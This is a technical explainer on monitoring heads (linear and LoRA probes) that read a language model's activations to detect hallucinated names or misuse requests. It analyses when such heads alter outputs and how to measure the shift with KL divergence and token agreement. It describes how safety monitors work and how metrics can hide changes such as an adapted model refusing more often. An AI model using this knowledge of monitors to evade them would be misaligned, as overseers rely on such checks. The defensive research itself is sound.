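# Monitoring Heads on Language Models: Detection Accuracy Against Preserved Output Quality

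## What a monitoring head is and how it can change a model's output

A monitoring head is a small classifier attached to a language model. It takes the model's internal activations as input and outputs a score for some property of the text, such as the chance that a name in an answer is false or that a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Developers use the score to warn a user, trigger a slower and more careful check, or stop an answer. Some heads are trained without changing the model, while others are trained along with changes to the model's own layers. Those layers also produce the text, so training them for better detection can change the model's answers.

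### How a language model computes text

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far. The software picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

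Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers, often several dozen. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Each layer updates the vector at every token position and passes the results to the next layer. These intermediate vectors are called activations or hidden states. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the latest position into next-token probabilities.

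Attention is the only component of a transformer that moves information between positions. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li et al., 2023) describes the steps. An attention layer multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For each position, it takes the dot product of the query with the key at that position and at every earlier one, divides the results by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and converts them into weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values at those positions.

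A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the serving software can compute them once and store them in a key-value cache. In the prompt phase (prefill), the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, fills the cache and computes the probabilities for the first new token. In the generation phase, it takes in one token per step, computes that token's query, key and value, and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. Kwon and colleagues put the cache at 800 KB per token for OPT-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, or up to 1.6 GB for a single request of 2,048 tokens. A monitor that needs a second cache, or needs the software to recompute the first, therefore takes significant memory and time.

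### The linear probe, and why developers want it inside the model

The simplest monitoring head is a linear probe, a single weighted sum of one layer's activations:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector at one layer and one token position, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z into the range from 0 to 1. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. For activations of length 4,096, the probe has 4,097 trainable numbers. To train it, developers run labelled texts through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights do not change during training.

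Heads read from different layers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a layer from the middle of the model to detect requests for cyberattacks. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, placed their head about 95% of the way up the model and scored every token of an answer for invented names, dates and citations. To judge a whole prompt, a head has to combine its per-token scores into one. A plain average works badly on long prompts because the low scores of many harmless lines offset the high scores of a few dangerous ones. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, instead took the highest value of a moving average. Other heads replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. As long as they only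 read activations from a frozen model, these variants affect the text no differently than a linear probe does.

Saving computation is the main reason to build the monitor into the generating model. A separate classifier has to process the text again, while a probe uses activations the model has already computed. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), which studies probes that predict whether a model needs an outside tool, reports under 0.7 milliseconds of added time on each of six models, compared with 10 to 100 milliseconds for a typical prefill pass. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) found that probes performed comparably to medium-sized language-model monitors while using six orders of magnitude less computation.

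A head can also score each token as it appears, in the same pass that computes the next one, whereas a standalone classifier runs at least one pass behind, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Checking facts against outside sources takes even longer, because one sentence can contain tens of claims, according to Obeso and colleagues, and each claim may need several searches.

### What an adapter below the head does

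A linear probe can pick up only what a weighted sum of the existing activations can express. Developers who want better detection can let the layers underneath adapt to the head, and the usual tool for this is the LoRA adapter, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Take a weight matrix W that turns an input x into Wx. The adapter leaves W frozen and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes

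y = (W + BA)x = Wx + BAx

The rank r, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank 8 adapter holds 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. The small rank saves memory in training, but it doesn't limit how far the output can move, because the entries of B and A can grow to any size during training. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so a new adapter has no effect and any later difference from the original model comes from training. The software can switch the adapter off by subtracting BA.

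A LoRA probe is a monitoring head trained together with LoRA adapters in the layers below it. Suppose a model has 32 layers, with an adapter in layer 10 and a head that reads layer 20. Training adjusts the adapter so that layer 10's changed output, after passing through layers 11 to 20, makes detection easier for the head. But the change also carries through layers 21 to 32 and the final matrix, so the next-token probabilities shift even though the weights in those upper layers are unchanged.

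The change also affects later tokens, because layers above the adapter compute keys and values from altered vectors, and later tokens attend to those keys and values. In *Activated LoRA*, Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025) explain that once an ordinary LoRA adapter modifies the attention blocks, the inputs to all downstream layers and tokens differ, so the adapted model cannot use the original model's key-value cache and has to process the entire input again.

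Developers can therefore choose between a shared path and a separate one. On a shared path, the layers adapted for the monitor also generate the text, in a single pass. On a separate path, the original weights generate the text, and the monitor's trained layers or extra tokens don't affect it. This requires some additional computation. Cunningham and colleagues preferred a separate path for their design, which branches off near the top of the model, and cited the risk of side effects on the main model's performance as one reason.

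### How users come to receive a different answer

Attaching a monitor can change what users receive in three ways: it can change the weights used to generate text, it can change the numerics or scheduling of the serving software, and its score can trigger an action that affects the output. A LoRA probe changes the weights if it shares a path with generation. A frozen probe cannot, because it adds nothing to the computation that produces the next token, but it can still affect what users receive in the other two ways.

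The numerical effect starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers depends on how many requests it handles together (the batch size) and on how the software splits each prompt. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the text diverges from there.

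*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows how visible this can be. The experimenters asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always selecting the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All the answers agreed for the first 102 tokens; at the next one, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the experimenters installed routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the number and version of the processors to the causes, and reports that in reasoning models an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain of thought and affect accuracy.

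None of that involved a monitor, but adding one matters here because the serving software has to extract the activations, which are bulky. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, a post about a widely used open-source serving engine, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that activations from four layers take up 268 MB for an 8,000-token sequence. Earlier extraction tools for vLLM often had to disable automatic batching and prefix caching, which reuses stored keys and values when prompts begin alike. The newer design keeps activations in the same kind of paged memory as the key-value cache, so these features can stay on. Schmitt-Ulms says the design also supports chunked prefill, the processing of a long prompt in pieces, but vLLM's documentation page, *Hidden State Extraction*, lists it as incompatible and tells operators to turn it off. Turning it off changes how the engine divides prompts, which may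 change the rounding even though the weights stay the same.

How a monitor extracts the model's internal states also matters. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in for vLLM with a passive mode, which captures internal states and leaves generation intact, and an active mode, which alters those states to steer the output. Ordinary software hooks work only when the engine launches its operations one by one. The plug-in's current version instead builds the capture step into the engine's prerecorded sequences of operations, and its developers report a small slowdown in decoding. "Intact" is best read as referring to the model's weights and activations. An operator would have to test whether the text matches word for word under load with the monitor on and off.

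A monitoring head changes the output most bluntly when the system acts on its score. In Kramár and colleagues' set-up, a score above a chosen threshold can trigger a misuse mitigation instead of normal generation. Obeso and colleagues tried a rule that stops an answer as soon as any token's score crosses the threshold and replaces it with an abstention such as "I don't know". The user then gets a refusal, even though the model may have computed exactly the same probabilities as it would without the head. If the alarm was false, the user loses a good answer, which is a greater change than most adapters would cause.

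### Measuring detection

How often such alarms go off depends on the threshold. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both and never lowers either. The AUC summarises performance over all thresholds in one number, the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

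Two detectors with the same AUC can behave very differently at the threshold a developer would use. Suppose a test set holds 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. Detector A scores 80 of the harmful requests above every harmless one, and the other 20 above 500 harmless requests and below the other 500. Its AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Detector B scores all 100 harmful requests above the same 900 harmless ones and below the remaining 100, so its AUC is also 0.90.

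| Detector and false positive rate | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1% | 80 | 20 | 10 | 990 | 80% |
| B at 1% | 0 | 100 | 10 | 990 | 0% |
| A at 10% | 80 | 20 | 100 | 900 | 80% |
| B at 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 900 | 100% |

At a 1% false positive rate B is useless, and at 10% it beats A. The example is extreme, but AUC always gives little weight to low false positive rates. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate from 0 to 100%, and the part below 1% can contribute at most 0.01. For a service with heavy traffic, that part may be the only one that matters, because a 1% rate already means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

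Recall at a fixed false positive rate measures detection at the relevant point, but it can be noisy. In the table, the 1% threshold depends on ten harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues therefore used a version of the AUC that spaces false positive rates logarithmically between 0.1% and 10%, which gives the low rates more weight without relying on any single point.

The ranking of real detectors can also depend on the metric. On a set of mathematics problems with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues had a slightly higher AUC than their linear probe (0.875 against 0.864) but lower recall at a 10% false positive rate (65% against 69%). Someone choosing by AUC would pick the LoRA probe, which catches fewer errors at that false positive rate and whose adapter risks altering the model's text.

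A fair comparison of monitoring heads therefore needs to weigh each design's recall, measured at the false positive rate the developer intends to use, against how much the text users receive differs from the original model's.

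## Theory: when outputs stay the same and when a tradeoff arises

A short proof shows that training a monitoring head cannot change the language model's next-token probabilities if none of the trained parameters are used to compute them. Frozen probes meet this condition. When some trained parameters are used to compute those probabilities, training has to balance detection accuracy against preserving output quality, and how much of either a developer must give up depends partly on which layer the head reads.

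### Heads off the route

The last weight matrix of a language model, the output matrix, turns the final state into one number per token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The logits for a text x are ℓ(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights used to compute them, and the head's score is s(x; θ, φ), where φ stands for the trained parameters. If φ doesn't appear in the formula for ℓ, changing φ doesn't change the logits, so every text gets the same next-token probabilities as before.

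The same holds for whole answers. The probability of an answer t₁, t₂, …, tₙ to a prompt q is a product:

p(t₁ | q) × p(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

None of the factors change, so their product doesn't either. The proof doesn't depend on the head's size or quality, but it does assume exact arithmetic and a score that triggers no action.

If a trained parameter is on the route to the model's output, the output is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, though it may not change. For example, a new LoRA adapter on that route has no effect while its B matrix is still zero.

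### The joint objective on a shared path

To train a head together with adapters in the generating layers, Obeso and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of two losses:

L = (1 − λ) L_probe + λ L_reg

L_probe measures how far the head's scores are from the labels. L_reg penalises changes to the language model, and the regularisation strength λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. For a linear probe on a frozen model, L_reg is constant, so any λ below 1 only rescales the probe loss. Obeso and colleagues therefore set λ to zero in this case.

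Obeso and colleagues tried two penalties. The first is the KL divergence between the adapted model and the original, averaged over token positions. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The second is the ordinary language-modelling loss, the average negative log probability that the adapted model assigns to the training text. This is a less direct safeguard because the original model may not minimise the loss, which keeps falling as the adapted model fits the training text more closely, including by memorising it. The main Llama probes were trained on answers from five different models, so a language-modelling penalty on that data favours imitating the mixture.

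At λ = 0, the objective includes only detection and does not penalise changes to the text. At λ = 1 with the KL penalty, the head receives no training signal and keeps its initial weights. The adapter also stays unchanged, because it starts at zero KL, which is already the minimum. The useful high-preservation setting is therefore a λ slightly below 1. With perfect optimisation, the solution at that setting comes close to the best detection available at zero KL.

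The scale of λ is misleading because its effect depends on the ratio μ = λ/(1 − λ), which is about 0.01 at λ = 0.01, 1 at λ = 0.5 and 99 at λ = 0.99. In the formulas of Obeso and colleagues, the probe loss includes a sum over tokens in which tokens inside a name or date count ten times, while the KL penalty is an average. Setting λ = 0.5 therefore does not weight the two goals equally in any absolute sense, and the same λ in another project could permit a much larger or smaller change.

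### The direction of the frontier

Suppose a developer fixes a KL budget, the largest divergence that an adapter may cause, and looks for the adapter and head with the best detection within it. Every adapter that satisfies a budget of 0.01 nats also satisfies a budget of 0.05 nats. The sets of permitted adapters are nested, so the best choice under the tighter budget is still available under the looser one:

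D*(0.01) ≤ D*(0.05)

D*(κ) is the best detection performance attainable under budget κ, by any fixed measure. The curve of D* against κ is the frontier, and it can't fall as the budget rises. A budget of zero still permits the unmodified model, so the frontier starts no lower than the performance of the best probe on the original activations of the same layer.

The argument is consistent with both a frontier that is flat from the start and a steep one. The slope depends on the model, the data and the property that the head detects, and only experiments can measure it.

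A training run can also miss the frontier. Gradient descent may stop at a poor solution, and it minimises a smooth loss on training examples instead of maximising recall on new ones. In the mathematics result of Obeso and colleagues, for example, the LoRA probe, trained on text about names and dates, had lower recall than the linear probe. The best possible LoRA probe could not have done worse, because the possible LoRA probes include every linear probe on the same layer (the case where B is zero). Apart from measurement noise, a plotted curve of trained probes therefore gives a lower bound on what was attainable.

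Changes in λ also have a predictable direction if optimisation is perfect. Let P₁ and R₁ be the probe loss and the penalty at a ratio μ₁, and P₂ and R₂ those at a larger ratio μ₂. Each solution is the best for its own ratio:

P₁ + μ₁R₁ ≤ P₂ + μ₁R₂
P₂ + μ₂R₂ ≤ P₁ + μ₂R₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (μ₂ − μ₁)(R₂ − R₁) ≤ 0, so R₂ ≤ R₁. The first line then gives P₁ ≤ P₂. More weight on preservation therefore never increases the penalty and never lowers the probe loss. If an experiment shows otherwise, either training was imperfect or the experimenters measured the penalty and probe loss on text other than the training text.

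*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) shows that when an adapter changes the logits by small amounts, the KL divergence is approximately half the variance of those changes across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. The divergence therefore grows with the square of the change, while the improvement in detection usually starts out proportional to the change. If a change of size s lowers the probe loss by g·s and produces a divergence of c·s² nats, a limit of κ nats allows a change of s = √(κ/c), which lowers the loss by g√(κ/c). Doubling the improvement requires a limit four times as high. On these assumptions, the frontier rises steeply from zero and then flattens, though g and c must be measured, and the approximation fails for large changes.

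### A head on the final state

When a head reads the final state, an adapter can almost never improve detection at zero KL.

Let u be the state after the model's final normalisation step and W the output matrix, so that the logits are Wu. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so two states u and u′ give the same probabilities exactly when all entries of W(u′ − u) are equal. In Llama-3.1-8B, W has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns, so this condition gives 128,255 equations in 4,096 unknowns. If the columns of W are linearly independent after subtracting each column's mean, the only solution is u′ = u.

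A matrix's singular values show whether this condition holds. They measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and a value of zero means the matrix maps that direction to zero. Xu computed them for ten models after folding in the normalisation weights and removing the column means. Only the two Qwen models had any values near zero, with two out of 4,096 in one and three out of 2,048 in the other.

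*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) gives a formula that computes the final state from the output by centring the log-probabilities and multiplying them by a pseudoinverse of the output matrix. So if an adapter has zero KL on every text the head scores, the head receives the same normalised states as before, and no head can do better on the adapted model than on the original.

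Retraining the output matrix as well would not help a linear probe. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem about two models that give identical probabilities on all inputs. If the states and the token vectors each span the whole space, then the two models' states, u and u′, are related by u = Au′ for some invertible matrix A. If the models share an output matrix, A is the identity. If their output matrices differ, a linear probe with weights w on the first model satisfies w·u = (Aᵀw)·u′, so every linear probe on one model has an exact equivalent on the other.

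The argument leaves two gaps, the first of which is scale. The final normalisation divides a state by its root-mean-square size, so doubling a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. A head that reads the state before this step can therefore use its length as a detection score, since both are a single number per token. In principle, an adapter could double the length of the state at every invented name. It would have to add a copy of each state to itself, which is difficult for a low-rank adapter because its additions lie in only a few directions. Reading the state after normalisation closes the gap, except that a small constant in the formula, included to prevent division by zero, preserves a trace of the length. Finlayson and colleagues note that this effect shrinks as models grow.

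The other gap is any direction that the output matrix maps to zero or nearly zero. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the spanning condition fails, some components of the state contribute nothing to the probabilities, so they can differ between models with identical outputs. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports such directions in GPT-2, where the singular values drop almost to zero at around the 755th of 768. But a change in these directions leaves the outputs the same only if the state's total length stays the same. If the state gets longer, the normalisation step divides it by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits and makes the prediction less confident. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) attributes changes in the uncertainty of a model's predictions to this mechanism.

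### How far a state can move at low cost

Allowing a KL divergence slightly above zero gives an adapter much more freedom to change the model's states. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between two models can approach zero while their states remain far from any linear relation. Their construction permutes the token vectors in the output matrix and lets them grow without limit, which an adapter below a frozen output matrix can't do. Such an adapter might still produce a smaller effect. For example, if it could raise the logit of a single one-in-a-million token by 5 whenever the text contains an invented name, the token's probability would rise to about 0.00015 and the KL divergence would be 0.0006 nats. A linear probe could read the signal easily, because a logit is a weighted sum of the final state's components. In a real model the logits of similar tokens would move too,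 so the KL divergence would be higher.

Directions with small singular values seem to be another place for such signals, since a state can move far along them while barely changing the logits. *HARP* (2025) reports that a hallucination detector reading only the weakest 5% of the output matrix's directions outperforms existing methods, so these directions contain useful information.

A small change in the logits can still change the prediction a lot. If the model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each, raising one logit by 0.2 and lowering the other by 0.2 changes the prediction by about 0.02 nats. The same shifts between two one-in-a-million tokens change it by about 0.00000004 nats. Xu tested this in ten models by replacing each final state's component in the weakest 5% of directions with its average value, and comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same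 length. In all ten models the replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did, yet on average it changed the prediction several times as much. It changed the most probable token in 25 to 48% of texts, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes. This happens because the differences between a model's leading candidates lie disproportionately along these weak directions.

Some directions do have little effect on predictions, though. Xu ranked directions by their expected effect on the prediction instead of by singular value. Removing the 20% with the smallest expected effect raised the language-modelling loss less than removing a random 20%, and by 0.28 to 1.42 nats less than removing the 20% with the smallest singular values. A KL penalty acts on predictions directly, so training an adapter under one should push the adapter toward using these directions. This is an inference,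 because Xu removed parts of final states in texts of up to 128 tokens and trained no adapters.

### A head on an earlier layer

When the head reads an earlier layer, the final-state argument no longer applies, because later layers may map two different vectors to the same final state. Take a toy model whose later layers use one coordinate z only through max(0, z), a common operation in neural networks. In the original model, z is −1 for every token. An adapter that sets z to −3 at invented names leaves max(0, z) at zero everywhere, so the output is identical, but a head that reads z can perfectly separate invented names from other tokens. Detection improves without increasing KL, so there is no tradeoff in this case.

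This is harder in real transformers because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a difference introduced at layer 20 persists to the end unless a later layer cancels it. Attention can also copy the difference to later tokens. Detection can improve without changing the outputs only if the adapter can produce a difference that helps the head and that later layers discard, and if training finds it. Developers could make this more likely by training further adapters above the head to remove what the lower ones added, which comes close to giving the monitor a separate path.

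There is little direct evidence on this point. Obeso and colleagues normally attached their head at layer 30 of the 32-layer Llama model. They noticed that some adapted models became more cautious about facts, but only when they trained the head on the last layer. This fits the idea that even a few layers above the head can absorb part of the change. But they call the observation anecdotal, and their examples come from one weak setting of the language-modelling penalty. Xu leaves open whether the findings about weak directions carry over to earlier layers.

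### A proposed formula for the loss

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, offer explicit equations for the tradeoff. Let S be the KL divergence between the activations for true and for invented content at layer l of L, let r be the adapter's rank and let α be the weight of the probe in training. With k in place of the paper's λ, to keep it apart from the regularisation strength, the equations are

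detection = sigmoid(β₀ + β₁S − γl/(Lr) − ηα)
language-modelling loss = L₀ + kαS

where L₀ is the loss of the frozen model and k is positive. If the second equation were right, the damage to the model would rise in a straight line with the weight on the probe.

Both equations are assumptions. The paper introduces them with "can be approximated" and "can be expressed as", and its main text neither derives them nor reports fitted values for the coefficients. The second equation also conflicts with the set-up, which attaches the probes to a frozen model. Because the model is frozen, the loss stays at L₀ for every layer and every α, so k would have to be zero.

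The equations are little better at describing a model with adapters. On text that the original model writes, the expected rise in language-modelling loss equals the KL divergence from the original to the adapted model, which for small changes grows with the square of the change. If the penalty stays fixed, the best size of change is proportional to α, so doubling α should quadruple this rise in loss. On other text, the change in loss also has a linear term that can be positive or negative, so the loss may fall. The detection equation also gets the direction of α's effect wrong. In the equation, more weight on the probe lowers detection, but under perfect optimisation more weight would never make the probe loss worse.

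Some results suggest that the model was not entirely frozen. Removing the KL penalty lowered the AUC by 0.023, and the language-modelling loss fell faster with the neural-network probe than with the linear one. On a frozen model, the penalty is constant and the loss doesn't depend on the probe, so both differences would have to come from noise or differences between the runs. The paper describes the KL term as a constraint on a probe with LoRA adapters, so some runs may have trained those adapters.

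The search for the best layer doesn't test the loss equation either. For each candidate layer, Liang and Wang's algorithm measures recall but calculates the language-modelling loss from the equation. It then rescales the losses so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which cancels L₀, k and α. For example, layers with S values of 1, 2 and 3 get rescaled losses of 0, 0.5 and 1 for any positive k and α. The term meant to penalise damage to the model therefore penalises layers where true and invented content are easy to tell apart.

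## Measuring change in the output distribution

Theory predicts the direction of the tradeoff but not its size, so developers have to measure how much an adapter changes a model's predictions. They can give the original and adapted models the same text and compare their next-token probabilities at every position.

### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure is the KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the vocabulary, it is

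KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/Q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v. Each term compares the probabilities that P and Q give to one token and weights the comparison by P. Swapping P and Q changes the weights, so it usually changes the result.

Suppose the original model gives "Paris" 99% and "Lyon" 1%, and the adapted model gives them 90% and 10%. Then KL(adapted‖original) is 0.144 nats and KL(original‖adapted) is 0.071. If the adapter makes the reverse change, the two values swap. An adapter that makes the model insert strange words therefore raises KL(adapted‖original) more than KL(original‖adapted), and one that makes it drop its usual caveats does the opposite. For small changes, the two values are nearly equal.

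Both directions of the KL divergence need the full set of probabilities. Many services sample only from the most probable tokens and set the probabilities of the rest to zero. If even one token has zero probability under Q but not under P, KL(P‖Q) is infinite. Developers should therefore compute the divergence before applying any such filter.

### Running both models on the same text

The standard procedure has four steps:

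1. Choose a set of prompts and keep it fixed.
2. Let the original model answer each prompt, and save the tokens.
3. Feed each prompt with its saved answer to both models, and compute both sets of next-token probabilities at every position in the answer.
4. Compute the KL divergence at each position and average over positions.

At the tenth token of an answer, for example, both models have read the prompt and the original model's first nine tokens, which together are called the prefix. Obeso and colleagues followed this procedure with 750 prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of demanding user requests, and computed KL(adapted‖original).

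The comparison is fast because neither model has to generate anything in step 3. Each processes the whole answer in parallel, which is three to five times as fast as generation according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a paper on checking whether a provider runs the model it advertises. Storage is a bigger problem. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the probabilities for one 500-token answer take up about 257 MB at four bytes each, so it makes sense to compute the divergence immediately and keep only one number per position.

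Both models must also receive exactly the same tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues audited five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, two of the services that differed most from the reference used an older chat template with an older system prompt. The auditors thought this probably explained much of the difference. A developer who wraps the prompt differently for the monitored model could wrongly attribute the resulting change in output to the adapter.

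The average divergence applies only to the prompts used to measure it. Obeso and colleagues trained their adapters mostly on fact-seeking questions but measured the divergence on general requests. The shift may be larger on text full of names and dates, where the adapter has the most information to pass to the head.

### Paths the original never takes

A bigger weakness is that the original model writes all the text. Suppose the original model starts one answer in 1,000 with "Sorry", the adapted model starts one in 20 that way, and the two give identical distributions at every other position in the original's answers. KL(adapted‖original) is then 0.148 nats at the first position and zero elsewhere, which averages to 0.0003 nats over a 500-token answer. The average is close to zero even though about 5% of users now get an answer that starts with "Sorry" and may well be a refusal.

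The procedure registers the changed first token but gives almost no information about what comes after "Sorry", because the original model's answers hardly ever start that way. If the adapted model then repeated the same sentence until it reached the length limit, the average would barely change.

A developer can address this by repeating the comparison on answers that the adapted model writes. If the average difference is much higher on those answers, the adapted model is reaching prefixes where the two models' predictions differ more. This requires an extra round of generation for each adapter, whereas the developer can reuse the original model's answers for every adapter.

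### What 0.0046 and 0.1048 nats mean

In Obeso and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, this average was 0.0046 nats per token for an adapter trained with a KL penalty and 0.1048 for one trained without any penalty.

Pinsker's inequality converts these values into limits on how much probability moves. It uses the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In the Paris example the total variation is 0.09, because 9 percentage points move from "Paris" to "Lyon". The inequality is

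total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

The bound holds in both directions of KL. It also holds for averages over positions, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. The average total variation, or share of probability moved, is therefore at most √(0.0046/2) ≈ 4.8% for the adapter trained with the penalty and √(0.1048/2) ≈ 23% for the one trained without it. The true figures may be much lower. In the Paris example, the smaller KL value gives a bound of 19%, about twice the actual 9%.

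Small differences per token add up over an answer. Over 500 tokens, the two averages give sums of 2.3 and 52 nats. Under one condition, such a sum equals the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole answers. The probability of an answer is a product of next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum over answers written by P gives the chain rule:

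KL over answers = average, over answers written by P, of Σ KL(P‖Q) at each prefix

P, the model in the first argument, must generate the prefixes by sampling from its full probability distribution, since always taking the most probable token would produce a different set of answers.

Obeso and colleagues computed KL(adapted‖original) on the original model's answers, so 2.3 and 52 are not exact values of the KL divergence in either direction. A developer can get an exact value by computing KL(original‖adapted) on the original's text or KL(adapted‖original) on the adapted model's text. The choice probably matters little when the two models are very close, but 0.1048 nats per token is enough for their answers to diverge.

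The sums are still useful as rough guides. If 2.3 nats were exact, a typical answer from the adapted model would be about ten times as probable under that model as under the original. For 52 nats, the factor would be above 10²². Someone with access to both sets of probabilities could easily distinguish the second pair of models using a single answer. But a reader might not notice any loss of quality, because a harmless rewording can add as much to the sum as a wrong date. Pinsker's inequality gives no useful bound on total variation for either sum, since even √(2.3/2) is above 1 and total variation cannot exceed 1.

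### Token agreement and language-modelling loss

Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. It is easy to explain and directly relevant to greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. But it doesn't measure how much the probabilities change. If the top two tokens go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the position counts as a disagreement, although only 2% of the probability has moved. A change from 99% and 1% to 51% and 49% still counts as agreement, although 48% has moved.

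Karvonen and colleagues used a version that also works for sampled text. The sampler in most serving software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If two runs use the same random seed, they add the same numbers, so any difference in the chosen token must come from the logits. The researchers generated answers to 2,000 prompts under various settings and replayed each answer through a reference copy of the model with the original seed. For each token, they recorded whether the reference copy would have picked it. If not, they recorded the gap between the token's total and the higher total of the reference copy's choice.

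The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. The reference ran on an H200 graphics processor, and the A100 is another type. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature, so a higher temperature makes its choices more random. The last column is the reference model's average negative log probability for the tokens in the text. The gap and loss columns leave out tokens that the reference's own sampling filters would have excluded, which were under 1% of the tokens in every row.

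| Change to the model that wrote the text | Same token | Mean gap | 99.9th percentile of gap | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, H200 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| None, A100 | 99% | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 8-bit weights | 97% | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.52 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.04 | 2.69 | 0.56 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Random choice between the top two tokens, 1% of the time | 99% | 0.01 | 2.45 | 0.50 |

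None of these runs involved a monitor, but they show how each measure responds to a known change. Agreement was still 76% with the right weights and the wrong seed, because at most positions one token is so probable that it is sampled whatever the seed. The range of agreement is therefore narrower than it seems, and a fall from 99% to 92% is substantial.

Mean loss detects the higher temperature well but misses the faulty sampler completely. When Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of the 4-bit model until its mean loss matched the reference, a detector based on loss did little better than chance, but the gap still revealed the change. An adapter could accidentally have a similar effect if it made the model's predictions worse but also more confident.

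Developers more often compute the adapted model's loss on a fixed text, or its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The expected rise in loss equals KL(original‖adapted) only on text sampled from the original model. Even there, this estimate is noisier than a direct computation of the divergence, because it uses only the probability of the token that occurred. On other text, such as encyclopedia articles, an unchanged perplexity is weak evidence that the model is unchanged.

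### Large shifts that a mean hides

Any average, including average KL, can obscure large changes to a few tokens, as the last row of the table shows. The faulty sampler and the 8-bit weights have the same mean gap, 0.01, but the faulty sampler leaves most tokens untouched and changes a few by a lot. Its gap is 0.00 at the 99th percentile and 2.45 at the 99.9th, compared with 0.24 and 1.03 for the 8-bit weights.

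On a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the mean gap did not separate the faulty sampler from ordinary variation between machines. Karvonen and colleagues then set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero before averaging. With 10,000 tokens per batch, the resulting mean separated the two perfectly.

An adapter trained to flag invented names might barely change the output distribution at most tokens but change it a lot wherever a name appears. Developers should therefore record the KL divergence at every position and report high percentiles along with the mean. They should also read the text around the largest values, because percentiles don't show whether the model swapped one synonym for another or changed the dose of a drug.

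### First divergence and two-sample tests

Comparisons on fixed text don't show what a user would receive. For greedy decoding, a simple alternative is to give both models the same prompt and count the identical tokens before their answers first differ. After that point, comparing the answers token by token is no longer useful, because the prefixes differ and one extra word shifts everything after it. The measure is also very sensitive to near-ties between candidate tokens, as the answers about Feynman collected by Thinking Machines showed.

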